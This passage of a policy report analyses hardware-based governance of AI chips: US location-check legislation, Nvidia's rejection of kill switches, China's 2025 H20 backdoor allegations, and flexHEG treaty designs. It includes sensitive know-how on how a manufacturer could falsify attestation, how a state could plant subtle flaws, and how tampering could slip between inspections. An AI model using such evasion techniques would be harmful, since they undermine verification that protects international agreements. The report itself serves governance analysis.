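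A more serious objection is that tracking requirements could drive away foreign buyers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to control commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American products too. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Huawei made those gains while the US was restricting chip sales to China and before any law required location checks, so they are better evidence about the effects of export bans than of tracking.

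Supporters argue that tracking could increase exports, because the US could safely sell chips to countries it now treats as smuggling risks. The 2025 Senate bill includes this argument in its opening provisions, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to recommend possible relaxations of export controls. A guaranteed faster license for chips with location checks would give manufacturers a commercial reason to support the checks. The June text requires only recommendations, so companies would take on a new duty without a guaranteed benefit.

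### Foster's licensing bill

The Chip Security Act could help Commerce find a diverted chip but would not let it turn the chip off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. Under that bill, advanced processors would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Foster has not published the details, including whether chips could use offline licenses or would have to contact a server.

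His party will control the House from January, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. It will still be harder to pass than a requirement for location checks. A chip that refuses to work without a license effectively has the kind of off-switch that Nvidia rejected in 2025. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have reassured critics by emphasising that the act doesn't require an off-switch. Some Republicans who support tracking where chips are may not want the government to decide whether the chips run.

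### Hardware, function or pressure

If companies objected mainly to new hardware, they should have readily accepted governance functions that existing chips can perform. Nvidia's record does not fit that pattern:

| Function | Could existing chips do it? | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a customer's weights and data | Yes | On sale since 2023 |
| Show operators where their chips are | Yes | Optional since December 2025 |
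| Verify location for government audits | Yes, on recent chips | Required of some foreign neoclouds from November 2026 |
| Count operations in confidential mode | The counters exist but are turned off | No such feature announced |
| Stop chips that lack a license | Perhaps, through firmware | Kill switches rejected in August 2025 |

Every function in the table would use features already on the chip or firmware that Nvidia could write for it. Nvidia's willingness to support a function depends much more on whom it serves than on the technology it needs. Nvidia sells features that protect its customers, took longer to require features that report on them, and has rejected features that could shut down their chips. Congress has followed a similar order. The Chip Security Act deals with location, leaves stronger measures to later study, and does not require limits on a chip's use.

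Political pressure best explains why Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers when it did. The software had been available for about a year, and the change came three days before Huang's Senate hearing, while Congress was deciding whether to pass a tracking law. The software had probably improved during that year, which may be part of the explanation. But Nvidia announced the requirement together with new compliance staff and site inspections, which looks more like a response to Congress than an ordinary product update. The requirement applies to only one group of customers, and because it is voluntary on Nvidia's part, the company could withdraw it more easily than it could ignore a law.

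No government has required a manufacturer to install a guarantee processor or a tamper-responsive enclosure, so purpose-built hardware has not faced a comparable test. Nvidia's record suggests that a processor that only produced evidence for the chip's owner to share would meet less resistance than one that could block the accelerator, even if both used the same circuits. Manufacturers would probably need a mandate or a large buyer before they installed either one. On Petrie and Aarne's schedule, if Commerce required new hardware only at the end of 2030 and manufacturers waited for that order, chips without it would remain useful for frontier training until sometime between autumn 2034 and late 2038.

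## Whether rival and third countries could accept either route

Washington can set conditions for exporting a chip, but the buyer's government decides whether to let it in and who may use it. In July 2025, when location checks were still a proposal in Congress, China's internet regulator publicly challenged Nvidia over them.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had just reversed an effective ban on the chip. CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), alleged serious security problems in Nvidia's chips. It noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown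 technologies were mature. CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and CAC did not open a formal security review, but the threat of a review was credible. In 2023 CAC reviewed the US memory maker Micron and failed it within about seven weeks, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips.

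Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

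CAC's statement named no experts and gave no technical details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor for that reason, according to a reader's comment under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The claim about experts may go back to Representative Foster. *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, on the Vietnamese trade site dientuungdung.vn, reports his view that many current chips, including Nvidia's, already contain technology for verifying location. This is true in that a chip with a signing key can answer a landmark server, but the operator can see and refuse the request.

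A social media account linked to Chinese state television made the stronger allegation that hardware backdoors allowed the H20 to be shut down remotely, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. A shutdown command would have to reach the GPU through the operator's own network and CPU, where the operator could block it. A chip that stopped unless somebody renewed its license would need no incoming command, but its owners would soon notice. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the allegation. Nvidia couldn't disprove it either, because outsiders would need the H20's secret design to check for hidden circuits.

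US policy probably did more to prompt the summons than any discovery about the chip. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to Foster's tracking bill and to President Trump's AI Action Plan, published the week before. The plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

### What Chinese companies bought afterwards

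By mid-August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in key confidential positions could use Chinese chips and operating systems to avoid foreign backdoors.

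The effect of security fears on ordinary commercial purchases is harder to judge, because Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry. After the US approved sales of the stronger H200, China withheld permission to import it. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, expected limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

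About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. CNA attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend on US technology and does not mention backdoors. Companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card.

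Even defense-related buyers kept some interest in Nvidia chips. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply blacklisted institutions, including military contractors. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records do not show how many were delivered, and some contracts may predate the warnings.

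The Chinese government seems to weigh the security risk against other concerns, and will accept it for commercial AI when the alternative is too little computing power. It is much less likely to accept that risk in military facilities, which a treaty might also have to cover.

There is less evidence that the dispute put off buyers elsewhere. Data-center operators in Southeast Asia have lost Chinese business because of US licensing rules rather than suspicions about the chips. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, since 19 November 2026 the US has required licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

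### What the manufacturer could falsify

Nvidia, an American company, certifies the keys of the chips used for its confidential computing, signs their firmware and keeps their design secret. China might fear that the Nvidia chips it owns could be used to spy on it or be shut down. If it were verifying American data centers, it would also have to consider that Washington could order Nvidia to help produce false reports.

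| What the verifier wants to know | Could Nvidia falsify it? |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the report | Yes, by certifying a key for a chip that doesn't exist or keeping a copy of a real key |
| The chip loaded the approved firmware | Yes, by approving firmware with a hidden function or building chips that report false measurements |
| The CPU started the approved virtual machine | Not alone if Intel or AMD made the CPU, but yes if Nvidia made it |
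| The chip is near a landmark server | Only by placing a copy of its key near the landmark |
| Old data matches a fingerprint the verifier already has | No |
| The site used as much power as the verifier's own meter shows | No |

An owner has to tamper with every server whose reports it wants to falsify, but a manufacturer could falsify them all by misusing one certificate authority, which might take only a few employees. Random inspections wouldn't reveal this misuse, because the chips would be unaltered. The verifier could still compare the reports with deliveries, power readings and network traffic, so the most useful supplements to Nvidia's signature are measurements made without Nvidia's involvement.

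The manufacturer's power to disrupt is more limited. Nvidia could withdraw a chip's certificate or stop supplying firmware updates. The chip would then fail attestation, but it would keep computing unless its firmware also required a license.

### Testing the open alternative

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report on uses between states, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect commercial security designs to be inadequate for treaties. Chip makers design for less determined attackers, rush to beat competitors, and sell to customers who cannot easily judge a chip's security. They also tie their security features closely to their other products, so a government would find it difficult to have another manufacturer copy those features. Aarne and Petrie would accept existing technology as an interim standard, then establish a permanent one by reviewing existing designs, developing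 a new one jointly, or having rival blocs supply overlapping parts.

Publishing the design lets every government look for flaws, but a participating state could contribute a flaw too subtle for the others to find. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, and if a guarantee processor used a predictable generator, a state that knew the weakness might work out the processor's encryption keys, even if the processor matched its published design exactly. Aarne and Petrie propose making the designers justify every choice over its alternatives. This makes sabotage harder, but reviewers could still miss a bad justification.

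Physically comparing finished chips with the design addresses a different danger, that the factory adds something to them. If the addition is in every chip, one competent examination is enough to find it. But if a state alters only 10 chips in a batch of 100,000 and sends them all to one sensitive site, a random sample of 300 from the whole batch has about a 3% chance of including any of them. The country receiving the chips should therefore choose its own samples from each site's deliveries.

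Another safeguard is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one designed and made by each bloc, and accept a result only if their outputs match. A processor with a hidden flaw then could not approve a forbidden training run by itself. But this check doesn't prevent leaks. If the foreign processor can read a developer's data, it might hide some of that data in the timing of its messages, so the domestic processor has to control what leaves the device.

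In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, the device locks down if the processors' outputs don't match, so either bloc could stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor produce wrong outputs. It would be safer for the device to withhold its signature and leave the accelerator running, although that gives up enforcement.

The two processors also need a trusted enclosure around the mechanism that compares them. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc, or having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both are motivated to make them hard to defeat. They would not have each bloc make the other's guarantee processors, because a flaw in the licensing function could let the maker restrict the other side's chips. They say duplication might raise the overhead, for example from 5% to 10%. By Petrie and Aarne's rough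 cost tolerances, a regulator could impose the lower overhead, but the higher one would need high-level political backing.

Requiring several governments to sign firmware updates stops any one of them from installing a malicious update. The number of signatures matters less than who signs. A five-of-seven rule would give China little protection if five of the seven were US allies. If each bloc has a veto, neither can force an update on the other, but a state that had planted a flaw could also veto its repair. The treaty would need to state what happens when a signer blocks a security fix. One option is for verifiers to stop relying on the affected function.

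Unlike Nvidia's attestation, this arrangement lets a country outside both blocs trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as the blocs don't collude.

### Reporting and remote shutdown

A compliance report reveals information about its sender. Harack and colleagues regard this as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements, because states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. Ordinary monitoring software can also reveal more than its operator intended. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Israeli security firm identified 32 export-controlled B300 GPUs in that network through an Nvidia monitoring tool that data-center operators install themselves and that outsiders can often reach. The firm couldn't tell where the chips were physically.

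A government can manage this risk by limiting what the reports contain, sending them through its own equipment, and stopping them in a crisis. Stopping them would raise suspicion and might end the agreement, but the data centers would keep working.

A country that can switch off another country's chips can use that power as a threat. Suppose a country's AI data centers run on seven-day licenses from the US. If the US stopped renewing them during a serious dispute, even one about trade or a military base, the country's services would start to fail within a week. The US could benefit from the threat without carrying it out. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates with states' consent and cannot shut down a nuclear facility remotely.

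Export licensing already gives the US some of this leverage over third countries, as operators in Southeast Asia have found, but mainly over chips they have not yet bought. Remote disablement would extend that leverage to chips they already own. A government might accept this in return for chips it could not otherwise get, but it would then have a strong reason to look for another supplier.

Ansari suggests that two states might accept remote disablement if they shared the authority to use it. But their leverage could still be unequal, because a country with ten million licensed chips would lose far more in a complete shutdown than one with two million. A country with many unlicensed chips could also refuse renewals and keep using those chips. The arrangement is fair only if it covers nearly all the relevant chips on both sides, including those made in China.

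### Chips made in China

Researchers and developers quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said Huawei's accelerators were roughly two generations behind the leading international chips. Chinese developers therefore still did most of their frontier training on foreign hardware, through partners abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that 24% of China's AI computing resources came from overseas data centers and 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

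Location checks and attestation are easiest to apply to the overseas 24%, because the operators depend on Nvidia for more chips. Owners of smuggled chips have a strong incentive not to respond to the checks. The remaining 54% presumably consists of Chinese chips and legal imports. If the new US rules reduce overseas access, Chinese companies will probably shift more work to domestic chips, and a scheme that relies on Nvidia's features would then cover less of China's AI development.

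China could require Huawei to build comparable features, with its own keys and signed firmware. That would help a Chinese regulator supervise Chinese developers. It would do little for the US, which could not rely on the chips' signatures without trusting Huawei. China would have the same problem with signatures from Nvidia's chips.

Equipment outside the accelerator doesn't have to depend on the accelerator maker's signature. Harack and colleagues, for example, describe a scheme with narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center and a separate, mutually verified data center that checks the results without revealing either side's secrets. A jointly designed guarantee processor on a network card could also work with Huawei's chips, but adapting it to the chips' connections and software would require Huawei's cooperation. Power meters and network taps would need less help from Huawei.

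Someone would also have to count the chips, and Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, data centers and AI chips without flexHEG protection, to keep states from stockpiling unprotected chips at undeclared sites. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to the factories central to its drive for self-sufficiency, while the US is still trying to deny those factories equipment.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found it "hard to imagine" Beijing working closely with Washington on governance while US hardware restrictions remained (*Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI*, The Star, 2025). His objection is to US policy around the hardware rather than to verification itself, which suggests that China might expect looser export controls in return for accepting verification.

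It also suggests that US lawmakers have made a treaty harder to reach by promoting location checks as a way to keep chips out of China. CAC cited that campaign in its complaint about the H20. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, presents computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, but it too groups controls on the movement of chips with changes to their design. Negotiators would have a better chance of reaching a treaty if they kept the two apart and proposed devices that apply equally to American and Chinese data centers.

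### Domestic, bilateral, treaty and voluntary settings

Ansari matches governance mechanisms to four political settings:

| Setting | Mechanisms Ansari considers most suitable |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud providers' records, customer identity checks, workload classification, TEE attestation, compute licensing |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment |
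| Multilateral treaty | On-chip meters, replay of saved training steps, flexHEG, inspections, off-switches, supply-chain controls |
| Voluntary action by companies | Providers' records, TEE attestation, internal licensing rules, refusal of service to customers |

Existing technology covers most of the domestic and voluntary layers, but much of the treaty layer still needs research. Ansari expects the layers to build on each other, as US–Soviet agreements preceded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

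The row for two states fits allies better than rivals. The US and Japan could use Nvidia's attestation because both can accept a US company as the root of trust. Between the US and China, remote attestation has the same weakness as in a multilateral treaty, and CAC objected to location checks. Export controls are in the row because Ansari treats the US controls on China as a one-sided version of a bilateral arrangement, but China never agreed to them. Whether the parties trust the manufacturer matters more than how many states sign. A US–China agreement would need the treaty row's mechanisms from the start, or would have to cover only what inspectors and independent meters can check.

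### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari's standard for treaty hardware, which follows the IAEA's, is that large-scale tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find. States will probably also accept tamper-evident seals more readily than hardware that enforces the rules, because seals can't shut chips down.

Seals work less well against the threat that Ansari considers most serious from states, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because nobody has to break the seals by opening the finished device. A treaty would therefore also need joint design and comparison of finished chips.

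Inspections could also come too late. At the rate used in the earlier examples, about 1,600 chips can reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 180 days. If inspectors visited a fleet of 100,000 chips twice a year and examined 300 at random each time, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 1,600 altered chips, assuming that every examination works. But if the owner altered the chips just after a visit, the training run could be finished by the next one. Resealing the chips would not recover a model that the owner had already copied elsewhere.

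Monthly visits would raise the number of altered chips needed to about 9,600, and that many would be more expensive and harder to hide. Sensors that send a regular signal could further shorten the delay in detection, if the host state allowed the connection. Late evidence should still deter a state that values the agreement more than one forbidden model, but not one that expects the model to give it a decisive advantage. To deal with such a state, the treaty would need either hardware that prevents the run or partners ready to respond within days of a missing signal.
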